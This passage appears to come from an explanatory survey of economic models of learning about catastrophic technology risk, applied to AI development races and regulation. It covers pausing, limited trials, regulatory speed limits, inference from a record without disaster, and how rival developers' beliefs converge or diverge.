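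Publishing failures doubles the speed of learning, but the firms respond by investing sooner, so a bad project has a 43 percent chance of attracting investment either way. If the two firms acted as one, shared their results and had a discount rate of 5 percent, they would wait 2.7 years before investing. That would cut that chance to about 1 percent and give them a joint expected profit of 0.13.

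Bobtcheff and colleagues find that a planner who fears bad investments more than the firms do would prefer failures to stay private. But in this model secrecy delays those investments without making them rarer. In an extension with two firms, the loser of the race also earns something from a good project, and one firm discloses its failures more often than the other. The best level of disclosure then rises with the loser's payoff, so Bobtcheff and colleagues recommend making the race less winner-takes-all before promoting disclosure.

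## When waiting and testing also reveal the risk

In Bobtcheff and colleagues' model of a race, firms learn by testing while they wait. In Keller and Rady's model, players learn only from use, so if everyone pauses, nobody learns anything until someone goes first. If time or research also reveals the danger, everyone can hold back and still learn.

### A danger that time alone reveals

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study a case that is very favorable to waiting. A planner decides, sector by sector, when an economy should replace an old technology with a new one whose productivity grows faster. With probability p, a disaster is on its way, meaning that the new technology will turn out to have harmful uses. If so, the disaster arrives at hazard rate λ, however many sectors are using the technology. Until it arrives, the planner's belief changes according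 to

dp = −λp(1 − p)dt.

This is Keller and Rady's rule for conclusive accidents with the number of users removed, so p falls at the same rate whether there are no users or many.

After a disaster, every sector that uses the new technology suffers damage in proportion to the technology's productivity, because a more capable technology does more harm when people misuse it. The planner would then return to the old technology, but each sector has probability η of being unable to switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman mention schools, which might be unable to give up language models even after learning that the models harm students. A sector should therefore adopt the new technology once the extra output exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck, which is proportional to p × λ × η.

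In the paper's numerical example, p starts at 0.20, and if a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Half of the sectors using the technology would get stuck, and the damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The discount rate is 4 percent. The two technologies start equally productive, but the old one improves by 2 percent a year and the new one by either 2.6 or 3.8 percent. The table applies the paper's formula to these numbers.

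| Years without a disaster | Belief p | Sectors that should use it, 2.6% growth | Sectors that should use it, 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.13 | 0% | under 1% |
| 20 | 0.08 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 0.05 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 0.03 | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 0.02 | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 0.01 | 100% | 100% |

Adoption is gradual because the least dangerous sectors can start while p is still fairly high, and the others have to wait until it falls. Adoption speeds up later because the damage the planner can accept rises roughly in proportion to 1/p. Most adoption happens only as learning lowers p. If p stayed at 0.20, only about 1 percent of sectors should be using the slower-growing technology after 40 years.

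The faster-growing technology should enter its first sector earlier, after about 9 years instead of 18, because it overtakes the old technology sooner. But it should take about 59 years to reach every sector, compared with 43 for the slower one. A sector that gets stuck suffers losses that grow with the technology. With a discount rate of 4 percent, a permanent loss that starts at 1 a year has a present value of 71 if it grows by 2.6 percent a year and 500 if it grows by 3.8 percent. Faster growth also makes the benefits more valuable, but a delay loses only the early years of them.

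This result depends on the assumption that damage rises in step with productivity and outweighs the benefits. In sectors where the technology would be worth keeping even after a disaster, faster growth can make faster adoption optimal.

Private firms in this model adopt too early because they ignore part of the damage. In one example, firms count only the square root of the damage, so those in a sector with damage of 4 act as if the damage were 2. The slower-growing technology then reaches every sector after about 31 years instead of 43. Acemoglu and Lensman show that temporarily banning the technology in the most harmful sectors can be better than no regulation, even if the government can't set a separate tax for each sector.

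Mostly for simplicity, they assume that learning doesn't depend on use, and they add that people can recognize many misuses before a technology is in full use. The assumption is reasonable for a technology that already has some users, but taken literally, it means that society learns about a technology's dangers even if nobody has ever used it.

### When somebody has to use it

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, compares this kind of learning, which he calls "lab learning", with learning from use. His model has two periods and one planner, who chooses how widely to adopt AI in each. Full adoption brings a benefit b per period and, if AI is harmful, damage d, which is larger than b. The chance of discovering harm equals adoption as a share of full adoption when the planner learns from use, but doesn't depend on adoption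 when the planner learns in the lab.

Suppose b is 1, d is 4 and both periods count equally. A planner with nothing to learn adopts AI if p is below b/d, which is 0.25. The next table shows the best level of adoption in the first period when p is just below 0.25 and when it is just above. The lab test in the last row always finds harm if there is any.

| How the planner learns | p = 0.20, reversible | p = 0.20, irreversible | p = 0.26, reversible | p = 0.26, irreversible |
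|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Only from use | 100% | 67% | 100% | 47% |
| From a lab test | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If the planner can reverse adoption, learning from use is a reason to adopt. The planner with p at 0.26 expects a small loss in the first period, but accepts it to find out whether AI is worth having in the second. If a lab test can provide that information without the loss, the same planner waits.

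If adoption is irreversible, learning from use moves both planners toward partial adoption. The more optimistic one holds back a third of adoption to limit the damage it couldn't undo, while the more pessimistic one tries AI on a limited scale. With the lab test, both wait. Even a much weaker test would make the optimistic planner wait if it caught more than a third of harmful technologies.

Gans's payoffs imply that learning from use justifies some adoption up to p = 0.40 if adoption is reversible and up to 0.29 if it isn't. The paper's printed formulas give 0.67 and 0.33, which are too high for those payoffs.

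The value of a pause therefore depends partly on what laboratories can find. Gans expects lab learning to work well where test conditions resemble real use, as they often do for drugs and building materials. It works less well when the harm comes from how people respond. A social media algorithm may look harmless in a short trial but change behavior once millions of people use it. In such cases, a delay may reveal little about the risk.

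### Two states that could wait for a safer version

Waiting has a different benefit in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. Its two states already know how likely each version of the technology is to cause a disaster. By waiting, they learn how to make it safer.

Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3. It moves up a level with a fixed probability in each period, whether or not anyone uses the technology. In each period, it can wait or use any version of the technology up to its level. More advanced versions are more likely to win the race, but a version at the limit of a state's knowledge is more dangerous than one a level below it. A state at level 3 can win without any risk. A state's payoff is 0 if it wins, −e if it loses and −1 if there is a disaster, where e is between 0 and 1 and measures the enmity between the states.

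In one of the paper's examples, an attempt has an 11 percent chance of disaster if a state uses the most advanced version it knows how to build and a 1 percent chance if it uses the version one level below. Each state has a 1 percent chance per period of moving up a level. Suppose the leader is at level 2, the laggard is at level 1, and an attempt with the level-1 version has a 14 percent chance of ending the race, in victory or disaster. The payoffs then imply that both states wait for level 3 if e is below 0.14. If e is between 0.14 and about 0.79, the laggard waits unless it catches up to level 2, when it can use the level-1 version with a risk of only 1 percent. If e is above about 0.79, the laggard uses the level-1 version immediately, at a risk of 11 percent.

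That gamble has an 11 percent chance of disaster and a 3 percent chance of victory. The laggard takes it because losing would be almost as bad as a disaster, and the leader may win if the laggard waits. If the level-1 version were slightly weaker, with a 12 percent chance of ending the race, the laggard would gamble only if e were above about 0.94. The leader may anticipate such a gamble and take more risk itself, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

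Safety research can also backfire here. In another of the paper's examples, where e is 0.3, both states use their most advanced version at every stage if its risk is below about 17 percent. If the risk is above 20 percent, there is an equilibrium in which neither state uses the technology while one is behind, and both use the safer version when they are level. Research that lowered the risk from 21 to 16 percent could therefore make a disaster more likely overall. Further improvements would eventually make the race safer again.

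Acemoglu and Lensman's planner gives up only some output by waiting. But a state in this race may lose to its rival while it waits, so it may proceed without learning more about the risk, even when both states would gain from waiting.

### Developers and regulators who disagree

A developer may think its system is safe while the regulator does not. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models this disagreement with one developer and two periods. The developer can first release its system to a limited number of users, which may reveal how harmful it is, and then either release it to everyone or withdraw it. Information about harm still comes from use, but a small amount of use may be enough.

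Suppose a million people could use the system, and a trial with 100,000 users would certainly produce the information. A smaller trial's chance of producing it is the square root of the fraction of those 100,000 users it includes, so a trial with 25,000 users has a 50 percent chance. If the regulator expects a loss of 0.50 per trial user now and, if the trial produces information, an average later gain of 0.05 for each of the million people, the best trial has 25,000 users. A developer that thinks the later gain is twice as large relative to the loss would want all 100,000.

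Taxes don't solve this problem well. If developers pay for harm after it happens, an optimistic developer expects to pay little and releases too much. The regulator could instead charge in advance for the harm it expects, with a correction for the developer's optimism. But the regulator can't observe that optimism, and the developer could lower its bill by pretending to be worried.

Guerreiro and colleagues therefore propose a two-stage rule. The regulator first either allows full release or caps the number of users at the best trial size. After seeing the results, it either allows full release or orders the developer to withdraw the system. The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes, because every developer in the model is at least as optimistic as the regulator and will use the whole cap. A developer more worried than the regulator might run too small a trial.

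The rule is optimal given the regulator's beliefs, so a regulator that misjudges the danger will also choose the wrong trial. Guerreiro and colleagues add that if release is irreversible, the regulator should allow systems with a positive expected benefit and ban the rest. But they represent irreversibility by giving the second period no weight, which removes any reason to learn. In Gans's model, a limited trial can still be worthwhile when its users can't go back, because it informs the decision about everyone else.

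Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as a real example of a limited release. They interpret it as a trial of the kind their model predicts.

### Rules for an unknown way of learning

In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) model a firm that decides how far to develop a technology it can't later undo, and learns about the danger as it goes. The regulator has some information of its own, but may not know how the firm learns or what else it might discover, so they look for rules that do best in the worst case.

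The best rule is an "adaptive sandbox". The firm pays no extra tax for going further until it reaches a hard limit, which the regulator moves as its own information changes. The regulator sets the limit by working out how far it would go if it controlled the technology itself.

The rule works because the firm is more willing to take risks than the regulator. If the firm stops before the limit, it must have learned something that would have made the regulator stop too. A tax on each step could interfere with the firm's decision to stop. But if the firm wants to go past the limit, the regulator can't tell whether the evidence of safety is strong or just strong enough to satisfy the firm.

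For example, suppose the firm will take the next step if p is below 0.5, but the regulator would only if p were below 0.2. The firm starts at 0.6, and a quiet spell lowers its belief to 0.4. It now goes ahead, although the regulator would still stop on the same evidence. Without the quiet spell, the firm would have stopped on its own. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this "weak optimism" and show that, without a hard limit, it can make the outcome arbitrarily bad for the regulator. Weak optimism arises naturally when harm is rare and severe, because most of a firm's experience is then quiet.

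*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) adds learning from the passage of time. The two kinds of learning can depend on each other. For example, a quick, wide release and a long, small trial could both miss a side effect that appears only after many people have used a technology for several years. The best worst-case rule is now a speed limit, a cap on the technology's scale at each date, which the regulator adjusts as it learns. A firm that chooses to go more slowly can still stop at a smaller scale if bad news arrives.

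When the technology can have only a finite number of levels, this is the only rule that has the best worst-case guarantee and that the regulator would never have a reason to abandon later. The argument for a speed limit also holds if society can use the time to reduce the harm, for example through safety research.

For these guarantees to hold, the regulator must understand its own evidence, though it doesn't need to know how the firm learns. If the regulator learns nothing, its limits are the same whatever happens, so a firm with excellent evidence of safety has to stop at the same point as one that is merely hopeful. Both papers also model only one firm. *Robust Technology Regulation* suggests treating an arms race as a single firm that is more willing to take risks, but this leaves out what rivals learn from each other.

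### The same belief with and without a test

With Gans's payoffs, changing the source of information can reverse a developer's decision. Suppose again that a harmless technology yields 1 per period, a harmful one yields −3 (a benefit of 1 minus damage of 4), and both periods count equally. The developer estimates p at 0.30 and can withdraw the technology after the first period.

If the danger can be discovered only through use, deploying now has an expected payoff of −0.2 in the first period. The developer then knows whether the technology is harmless and continues only if it is, which adds 0.7 on average, for a total of 0.5. If the developer stays out, it learns nothing and gets 0, so it should deploy.

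Now suppose a free test in the first period would settle the question. Waiting for the result yields nothing in that period and 0.7 on average in the second. Deploying immediately still yields 0.5, so the developer should wait.

Waiting is better than deploying only if the test catches at least 78 percent of harmful technologies. A test that catches half makes waiting worth 0.25, which is better than staying out for good but worse than deploying. If the developer couldn't withdraw the technology, full deployment would be worth −0.4 on average, and waiting would be better even without a test.

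When two developers have no test, one can learn the risk from the other's deployment. Suppose the technology is either harmful for both or harmless for both, developers can withdraw it after deployment, and each bears only its own losses. If one deploys, the other expects 0.7 from watching and 0.5 from deploying too. If neither deploys, both get 0. Each therefore wants the other to go first, but would rather go first itself than have nobody deploy. A free and conclusive test would give both developers 0.7 without either taking the risk.

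## What growth without disaster says about the next step

In most of the models so far, players take the same risk repeatedly, so a year without catastrophe is evidence about the risk in the next year. But AI developers keep moving to more capable systems, and a safe record with today's system is evidence about the next one only if the two are similar in the ways that affect the risk.

Suppose that disaster happens as soon as capability crosses a threshold, and that nobody knows where the threshold is. Developers who have reached level x without a disaster know that the threshold is above x. The risk they should expect from the next step depends on where they thought the threshold might be before they started.

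### One quiet history, three lessons

Suppose first, using invented numbers, that the threshold for disaster is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10 units of capability. Developers who reach 8 without disaster know that the threshold lies between 8 and 10, so the next unit has a 50 percent chance of causing disaster, up from 10 percent for the first unit.

Now suppose that every small step carries the same risk, and that developers know the hazard rate is 0.2 per unit. The threshold then follows an exponential distribution, so the next unit is as dangerous after reaching 8 without a disaster as it was at 0.

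Finally, suppose that every step carries the same risk but nobody knows how large it is. Survival is then evidence that the rate is low, as in models where players learn about a fixed accident rate. If beliefs about the rate follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.2, the chance of surviving to x is 5/(5 + x) and the hazard rate is 1/(5 + x). The hazard rate therefore falls from 0.20 at x = 0 to 0.05 after survival to x = 15.

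| Level reached safely | Threshold uniform on 0 to 10 | Known rate of 0.2 | Unknown rate with mean 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 18% | 17% |
| 4 | 17% | 18% | 10% |
| 8 | 50% | 18% | 7% |
| 15 | – | 18% | 5% |

*Chance of disaster in the next unit of capability.*

Reaching 8 safely is weak evidence of which column is right. The chance of doing so was 20 percent with the uniform threshold, 20 percent with the known rate and 38 percent with the unknown rate. A developer who began undecided would lean only slightly toward the unknown-rate column, the reassuring one.

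Developers can become more confident that a technology is safe while its next step becomes more dangerous. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a disaster threshold exists, and that if it does, it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10. If developers reach 8 without disaster, the probability that a threshold exists falls from 50 to 17 percent, but the chance of disaster in the next unit rises from 5 to 8 percent.

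### How far two firms go

Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* can be read as a race toward an unknown threshold. Two firms advance at the same speed until each chooses to stop, and neither can restart. The hazard rate of disaster depends on the level of the more advanced firm, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, there is no more risk, as if the level they reached had proved safe.

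A firm deciding whether to continue compares the hazard rate with the rate at which more capability would raise its profits. This comparison gives two limits on how far the leading firm goes. The upper limit is the capability at which a firm would stop if it were tied with its rival and expected the rival to advance no further. The lower limit is the capability at which it would stop if its rival had never advanced.

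In one of the paper's examples, firms compete for shares of a prize. With one set of numbers, a firm's progress increases the prize at a rate of 0.3 per unit and, when the firms are level, increases that firm's share at a rate of 0.5. The hazard rate is 0.2 × exp(0.4x), which equals 0.8, the sum of the two gains, at the upper limit. If the firms could agree on a common stopping point, they would ignore the gain in share, since one firm's gain is the other's loss, and stop at a hazard rate of 0.3.

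| Stopping point | Level | Chance of disaster on the way |
|---|---|---|
| Best common stopping point | 1.0 | 22% |
| Lower limit in equilibrium | 1.9 | 44% |
| Upper limit in equilibrium | 3.5 | 78% |

The firms can't keep to the best common stopping point because, if one stopped there, the other would continue and take some of its share. At the upper limit, a firm is no longer tempted to continue after its rival stops, so each can stop knowing that the other will see this and stop too. Fudenberg and Koh also construct an equilibrium in which one firm is designated to stop first. With these numbers, both firms go to the upper limit.

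### Slow news and distrust

This argument requires each firm to see at once that the other has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a random delay before a firm sees that its rival has stopped. In their example, disaster comes after one year of racing on average. Racing forever is worth 1.2 times a firm's current yearly profit, while stopping together is worth 10 times. If there is no delay, both firms stop at the start.

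If the news takes more than 15 years to arrive on average, there is also an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops. The limit is so long because racing is so dangerous. With a hazard rate of 0.6 a year instead of 1, an average delay of seven years would be enough. When news arrives faster than the limit, every equilibrium in this example ends with both firms stopping, though each may race a little longer in the hope that the other will stop first. The expected overshoot is at most roughly proportional to the delay.

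Distrust does more damage. Suppose each firm thinks that its rival may be of a kind that never stops, whatever happens. A rival convinced that the hazard is negligible might behave in the same way. With an average delay of two years, the paper's formulas give three outcomes:

- If a firm puts the chance that its rival is willing to stop below 9 percent, every equilibrium is a race to disaster.
- Between 9 and 17 percent, racing forever and stopping immediately are both equilibria for willing firms.
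- Above 17 percent, willing firms become less likely to race forever as trust grows. At 50 percent, the chance that two willing firms never stop is at most 4 percent.

Faster news about whether a rival has stopped can make things worse. Suppose the chance that a rival is willing to stop is 8 percent. If the news takes more than 2.3 years to arrive on average, two willing firms can stop together at the start. If it takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, they race in every equilibrium, because each would rather keep going until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. It is better to stop first and wait for the other to follow only if the average delay is less than about seven months.

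### When the safe level rises

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, safety research steadily raises the safe level of capability, and firms can pause and start again. When the leading firm is above the safe level, both firms face a known hazard rate, even during a pause.

In the racing equilibrium, both firms always advance at full speed. In the pacing equilibrium, two firms tied at the safe level advance only as fast as safety research. If one firm is slightly ahead, it keeps to that pace while the other catches up.

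Suppose a firm's own progress at full speed raises its profits by 20 percent a year and its rival's progress at full speed lowers them by 10 percent, while safety research advances at half that speed. The discount rate is 20 percent, and the hazard rate above the safe level is 7.5 percent a year. Racing and pacing are then both equilibria. Racing brings a 53 percent chance of disaster within ten years and is worth 5.7 times a firm's initial yearly profit. Pacing brings no risk and is worth 6.7 times that profit.

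However, restraint has to begin early. If two firms at the same level are so far ahead of safety research that it would need more than 1.4 years to catch up, they race even in the pacing equilibrium. While they waited, they would forgo growth and still be exposed to disaster.

Restraint also fails if firms can hide new systems for too long before deploying them. With the same numbers, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas give a limit of 4.3 years. The limit falls to 1.4 years at a hazard rate of 6 percent and rises to 9.8 years at 9 percent. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside the firms, such as the research organisation METR, could reduce the problem by revealing progress before deployment.

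### If the firms did not know the hazard

In both papers, the firms know the hazard function. They can know it even when they are uncertain about the underlying risk. If rivals share the same beliefs about an unknown threshold, and survival is their only evidence, they can work out in advance the hazard they would face at every level. In the illustration, the rate of 1/(5 + x) is a known function of x, even though nobody knows the underlying rate.

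But *Racing to Ruin* assumes that the hazard never falls as capability grows, which rules out the case in which survival is reassuring. A single firm can illustrate that case. Suppose it advances one unit a year, its profits grow by 15 percent a year, and its discount rate is 20 percent. Stopping immediately is worth 5 times its current yearly profit. If the firm knows that the hazard rate is 0.2, continuing forever is worth only 4 times that profit, so it stops. If the rate is unknown with a mean of 0.2, continuing is worth 6.7 times that profit, so it continues.

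The average danger is the same at the start, but the possibility of a very low rate adds a lot of value, because the firm would then survive to enjoy many years of growth. Once it starts, it never has a reason to stop, even though its chance of surviving 20 years is only 20 percent.

Uncertainty could also make the choice between racing and pacing depend on history. In the earlier pacing example, suppose the hazard rate above the safe level is either 2 or 12 percent, and let p, the probability that it is 12 percent, start at 0.50. Racing forever is worth 6.4 times initial profit and pacing 6.7 times. Firms that pace take no risk, so they learn nothing about the hazard and have no new reason to speed up. But if they had raced for 2.4 years and survived, p would have fallen to 0.44 and racing would look as good as pacing, and after that better, even if they could return to the safe level at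 no cost. Two pairs of firms with the same initial beliefs could therefore come to disagree about whether restraint is worthwhile, because only one pair had raced and survived.

### Small steps and leaps

In Diekert's reservoir game, a safe step confirms only the level it reaches, which he calls "affirmative" learning.

The threshold in the earlier example is uniform, so rivals become more careful as safe use grows. With five rivals and a safe level of 0.3, total use rises by 0.39. At a safe level of 0.5, total use would rise by only 0.14, and above 0.61 it wouldn't rise at all.

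The size of the steps also affects how far the rivals go. The five rivals' jump from 0.3 to 0.69 carries a 56 percent chance of ruining the reservoir. If they could take only small steps, Diekert's formulas imply that they would stop at about 0.61, with a 44 percent chance of ruin. The last part of a large jump adds little risk, because the jump may already have ruined the reservoir by then, and players get the extra water in the first period either way. Players who check after each small step know that the reservoir is still intact and that going further could ruin it.

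Caution can also be the better choice in this game when a player has considerable distrust of the others. In an example with ten players, this holds over a wide range of safe levels, even for a player who thinks there is a 50 percent chance that all the others will take as much as they can.

Small steps help only if players find out quickly that they have gone too far. Diekert argues that players would still take at most one step if collapse were delayed, because nothing they did afterward could undo crossing the threshold. But they would no longer know whether the level they had reached was safe.

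### Disasters already on their way

In *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, Liski and Salanié (2026) study a planner who faces this problem. They compare it to skating on thin ice, where the first crack starts the catastrophe but the ice may hold for a while. A skater might hear that crack, but the planner sees only the final break. A quiet period may therefore mean that nothing has gone wrong, or that a catastrophe has started but not yet struck.

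The "legacy of the past" is the probability that a catastrophe is already under way. Let A be the initial probability that the threshold lies below the highest level reached and the catastrophe has not yet struck, and let B be the initial probability that the threshold lies above that level. The legacy is then A/(A + B). If the delay is exponentially distributed with a mean of m years, a catastrophe triggered t years ago has a probability of exp(−t/m) of not having struck yet.

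The next table applies this to the threshold distributed uniformly between 0 and 10, with an average delay of five years. Developers climb to level 8 at different speeds and then stay there.

| Time taken to reach 8 | Legacy on arrival | After 5 more quiet years | After 10 more quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| 8 years | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| 32 years | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.08 |

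Without a delay, every entry would be zero. A delay can make the same clean record at the same level much more or less reassuring, depending on how quickly developers got there. A fast climb leaves less time for past mistakes to show, so a pause after a fast climb is especially informative.

For developers who took eight years, the chance that the next unit will trigger a new catastrophe is 17 percent, compared with 50 percent in the original illustration. The figure is lower only because a catastrophe is probably already under way.

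How the planner should respond to a larger legacy depends on whether it can still limit the damage. If it can do little, a larger legacy makes it go further, because a new step matters less when the catastrophe is probably coming anyway. The planner then enjoys the benefits while they last, which Liski and Salanié call fatalism. If retreating to a lower level would greatly reduce the damage, a larger legacy makes the planner more cautious. It may pull back at first, then advance again as quiet years reduce the legacy, eventually passing the level it retreated from.

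An extension of *Racing to Ruin* has a similar effect for a different reason. If the hazard persists after both firms stop, stopping protects them less. The restraint on a firm is then the rate at which the hazard grows with capability, divided by the sum of the discount rate and the existing hazard. In the prize example, with a discount rate of 10 percent, this ratio never exceeds 0.4, while a firm level with its rival gains at a rate of 0.8. Firms in this position have, in Fudenberg and Koh's words, "nothing left to lose", so the upper limit of 3.5 disappears.

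### What survivors can learn from survival

A more basic objection is that nobody could observe a record that includes human extinction. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that people who estimate risks from past frequencies therefore systematically underestimate catastrophes that would leave no observers. For events certain to wipe out humanity, they conclude that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates". If they are right, growth without disaster is no evidence about the risk of extinction from AI, since survivors would see a record without extinction however high the risk was.

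In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) replies that this leaves out half of the evidence. He imagines a planet where each generation may suffer a volcanic eruption, and each eruption may end all life. Suppose half of all eruptions are fatal, and the inhabitants find two eruptions in the past 20 generations, a frequency of 10 percent.

Planets that survive have had fewer eruptions than the true rate would suggest. If the inhabitants corrected only for this, they would estimate the true rate at 18 percent. But a planet with a rate of 18 percent has only a 15 percent chance of surviving for 20 generations, compared with 36 percent if the rate is 10 percent. Survival is therefore evidence for a lower rate. The two corrections cancel exactly, so the best-supported rate is the observed 10 percent.

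The same reasoning applies when every eruption is fatal. Anyone who survives will find no eruptions in their past, but their survival was not guaranteed. Thomas contrasts this with a woman who fishes with a net that has six-inch holes. She would catch no small fish however many there were, so she learns nothing about their number from catching none. The inhabitants' survival is evidence because it was more likely if eruptions were rare.

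Thomas also imagines a Martian who watches the planet from a safe distance. She can clearly learn from its survival, and he argues that the inhabitants should draw the same conclusion. *Anthropically Blind*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds the objection that the anthropic shadow is reflectively inconsistent, meaning that people who expected to reason this way later would want to stop themselves.

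Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, infers from the original argument that a natural catastrophe may be long overdue, and that surprisingly small human actions could set it off. That inference loses much of its support if Thomas is right that survival counts as evidence.

Thomas has the stronger argument, as the unknown-rate illustration shows. If many separate races had hazard rates drawn from the distribution used there, a quarter of them would reach level 15 without a disaster. The rivals in those races would face an average hazard rate of 0.05, just as they believed. Their survival would not mislead them on average, unless they had chosen the wrong distribution.

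Selection does cause bias when somebody picks a record because it is clean. Thomas gives the example of a researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and notes that none has had a fatal heart attack. Similarly, if ten developers took a risk and accidents put nine of them out of business, the tenth would have to count the other nine rather than treat its own record as typical.

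## Rivals who start with different beliefs

Most of the models so far start every player with the same belief. But AI developers may disagree about the danger before they have any track record to judge it by. If an optimist and a pessimist see the same record without disaster and agree on what it means, their beliefs will eventually converge, though they may first move further apart. If they disagree about what the record means, their beliefs may never converge.

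A player's prior is its belief before it sees any evidence. Robert Aumann proved that people with the same prior cannot knowingly "agree to disagree". As Bonomi (2025) points out in *Team Disagreement and Productive Persuasion*, the theorem does not apply to people whose priors differ, so such players can know each other's estimates and each still think the other is wrong.

### The same evidence from two starting points

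Suppose two developers agree on the hazard rates and differ only in their priors. A quiet spell then multiplies both developers' odds of danger by the same factor, so the ratio between their odds stays constant, as does the gap between their log-odds (the logarithms of the odds). The gap between their probabilities does change, because a given change in log-odds moves a probability most when it is near one half.

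In the next table, a pessimist starts out believing the technology is dangerous with probability 0.99, and an optimist with probability 0.50. The second column gives the years of accident-free use needed, assuming a dangerous technology causes an accident every five years on average and a harmless one never does.

| Evidence cuts the odds by a factor of | Years of use | Pessimist | Optimist | Gap |
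|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 12 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 23 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| 1,000 | 35 | 0.09 | 0.001 | 0.09 |

After twelve years without a catastrophe, the two rivals' beliefs are much further apart than when they started, although both have updated correctly on the same evidence. The optimist now thinks the question is nearly settled, while the pessimist has barely changed their mind. The gap takes another eleven years to shrink back to its original size.

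The gap between two developers' estimates is widest when the estimates add up to 1. Years without an accident therefore widen the gap at first if the estimates add up to more than 1, and narrow it from the start if they add up to less. An accident brings this pair's estimates closer together. A conclusive accident raises both to 1 at once. One that only quadruples the odds of danger raises the optimist's estimate to 0.80 and the pessimist's to just above 0.99, which narrows the gap to 0.20.

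### When quiet years mean nothing to one rival

Suppose developers A and B both start at p = 0.50 but have different theories of the danger. A thinks a dangerous technology would cause accidents at a rate of 0.2 a year at any level of capability. B thinks it would do so only above a certain level, which today's systems have not reached.

After ten quiet years below that level, A's estimate falls to 0.12 and B's stays at 0.50. B's odds are then 7 times A's, rising to 55 times after twenty quiet years. If the developers then move above the level, B starts to learn too, but the ratio stays at 55 because both sets of odds now fall at the same rate. B seems to A to be ignoring a long clean record, but B thinks that record is irrelevant.

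B may be unsure which theory is right. Suppose it initially puts the chance that the technology is harmless at 50 percent, the chance that it is dangerous at any capability at 25 percent, and the chance that it is dangerous only above the level at 25 percent. Ten quiet years nearly eliminate the second possibility, and B's estimate of danger falls to 36 percent. But it can't fall below 33 percent while capability stays under the level, because a harmless technology and one that is dangerous only above the level produce the same record until then. If A initially puts the chance of danger only above the level at 1 percent, its estimate can fall to 2 percent. A and B can therefore watch the same systems indefinitely and still disagree, with estimates of 2 and 33 percent.

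This disagreement matters most when somebody proposes the next step up in capability. As in the threshold models, B can't infer from a clean record at lower levels that the next step is safe.

### A theorem about merging opinions

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that, under one condition, people with different priors who watch the same endless stream of data will come to make the same forecasts. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* states the result formally. Let P and Q be the probabilities that two people give to every possible sequence of observations. If P gives a positive probability to every event to which Q does, the person with beliefs Q is certain that the largest difference between the two people's probabilities for any future event will shrink to zero. If the condition also holds in the other direction, both people are certain of this. In the plainer words of Miller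 and Sanchirico's *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"* (1996), the two must "agree on what events are possible".

The optimist and pessimist at 0.50 and 0.99 meet the condition in both directions, but a developer that is certain its technology is harmless meets it in only one. This developer expects that no accident will ever happen. A rival at 0.50 also considers that possible, so the developer can be sure the rival will come to agree with it. The rival can't be sure of the reverse, because an accident might happen, and Bayes' rule does not determine what the developer would believe after an event it had considered impossible.

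The theorem guarantees that rivals will come to agree about future observations, but they can still disagree widely about the danger. While capability stays below B's level, A and B soon agree that next year will be quiet, yet one puts the danger at 0.12 and the other at 0.50. If two developers both refuse to use the technology, they agree that they will observe nothing, and their disagreement about the danger never shrinks.

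### Small doubts about what the evidence means

In *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) ask whether people still end up agreeing if they are slightly unsure how to interpret the evidence. In the standard model, everyone knows how often each signal appears in each state of the world, so an endless record of signals reveals the state and people with different priors come to agree. They prove that for every such model there are arbitrarily small doubts about the signals that leave people with substantially different beliefs forever.

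The paper's simplest example has two states and two signals. We can illustrate it with invented numbers for two developers who watch a system take safety tests. Developer A expects a harmless system to pass about 80 percent of the tests and a dangerous one about 20 percent. Developer B expects about 75 and 25 percent. Each thinks these rates could be off by up to one percentage point either way. Each also sees a 1 percent chance that the tests are uninformative, in which case any pass rate is equally likely for either kind of system. A starts at p = 0.33 and B at p = 0.67, and the system passes exactly 80 percent of its tests.

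| Tests taken | A's estimate of danger | B's estimate of danger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 10 | under 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 100 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |
| 1,000 | under 0.01 | 0.20 |
| 2,000 | under 0.01 | 0.66 |

The two developers agree at first, because ten or a hundred tests are too few to distinguish a pass rate of 80 percent from one of 75 percent. Two thousand tests are enough, and B then concludes that the tests are uninformative and returns almost to its prior. If the pass rate had been 75 percent, A would have concluded that the tests were uninformative, and B would have been convinced by them. Before the tests begin, each developer is about 99 percent sure that it will learn the truth and that its rival won't.

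This rise and fall of agreement is a general result in the paper. If the doubts are small enough, people come to agree closely for a long time, then drift apart as the record becomes detailed enough for their interpretations to matter.

Acemoglu and colleagues find that, in a broad class of cases, whether tiny doubts can prevent agreement depends on how much probability people give to signal frequencies far from the ones they expect. Such doubts can prevent agreement if that probability shrinks slowly with distance, as in a Pareto distribution, but not if it shrinks as fast as in a normal distribution.

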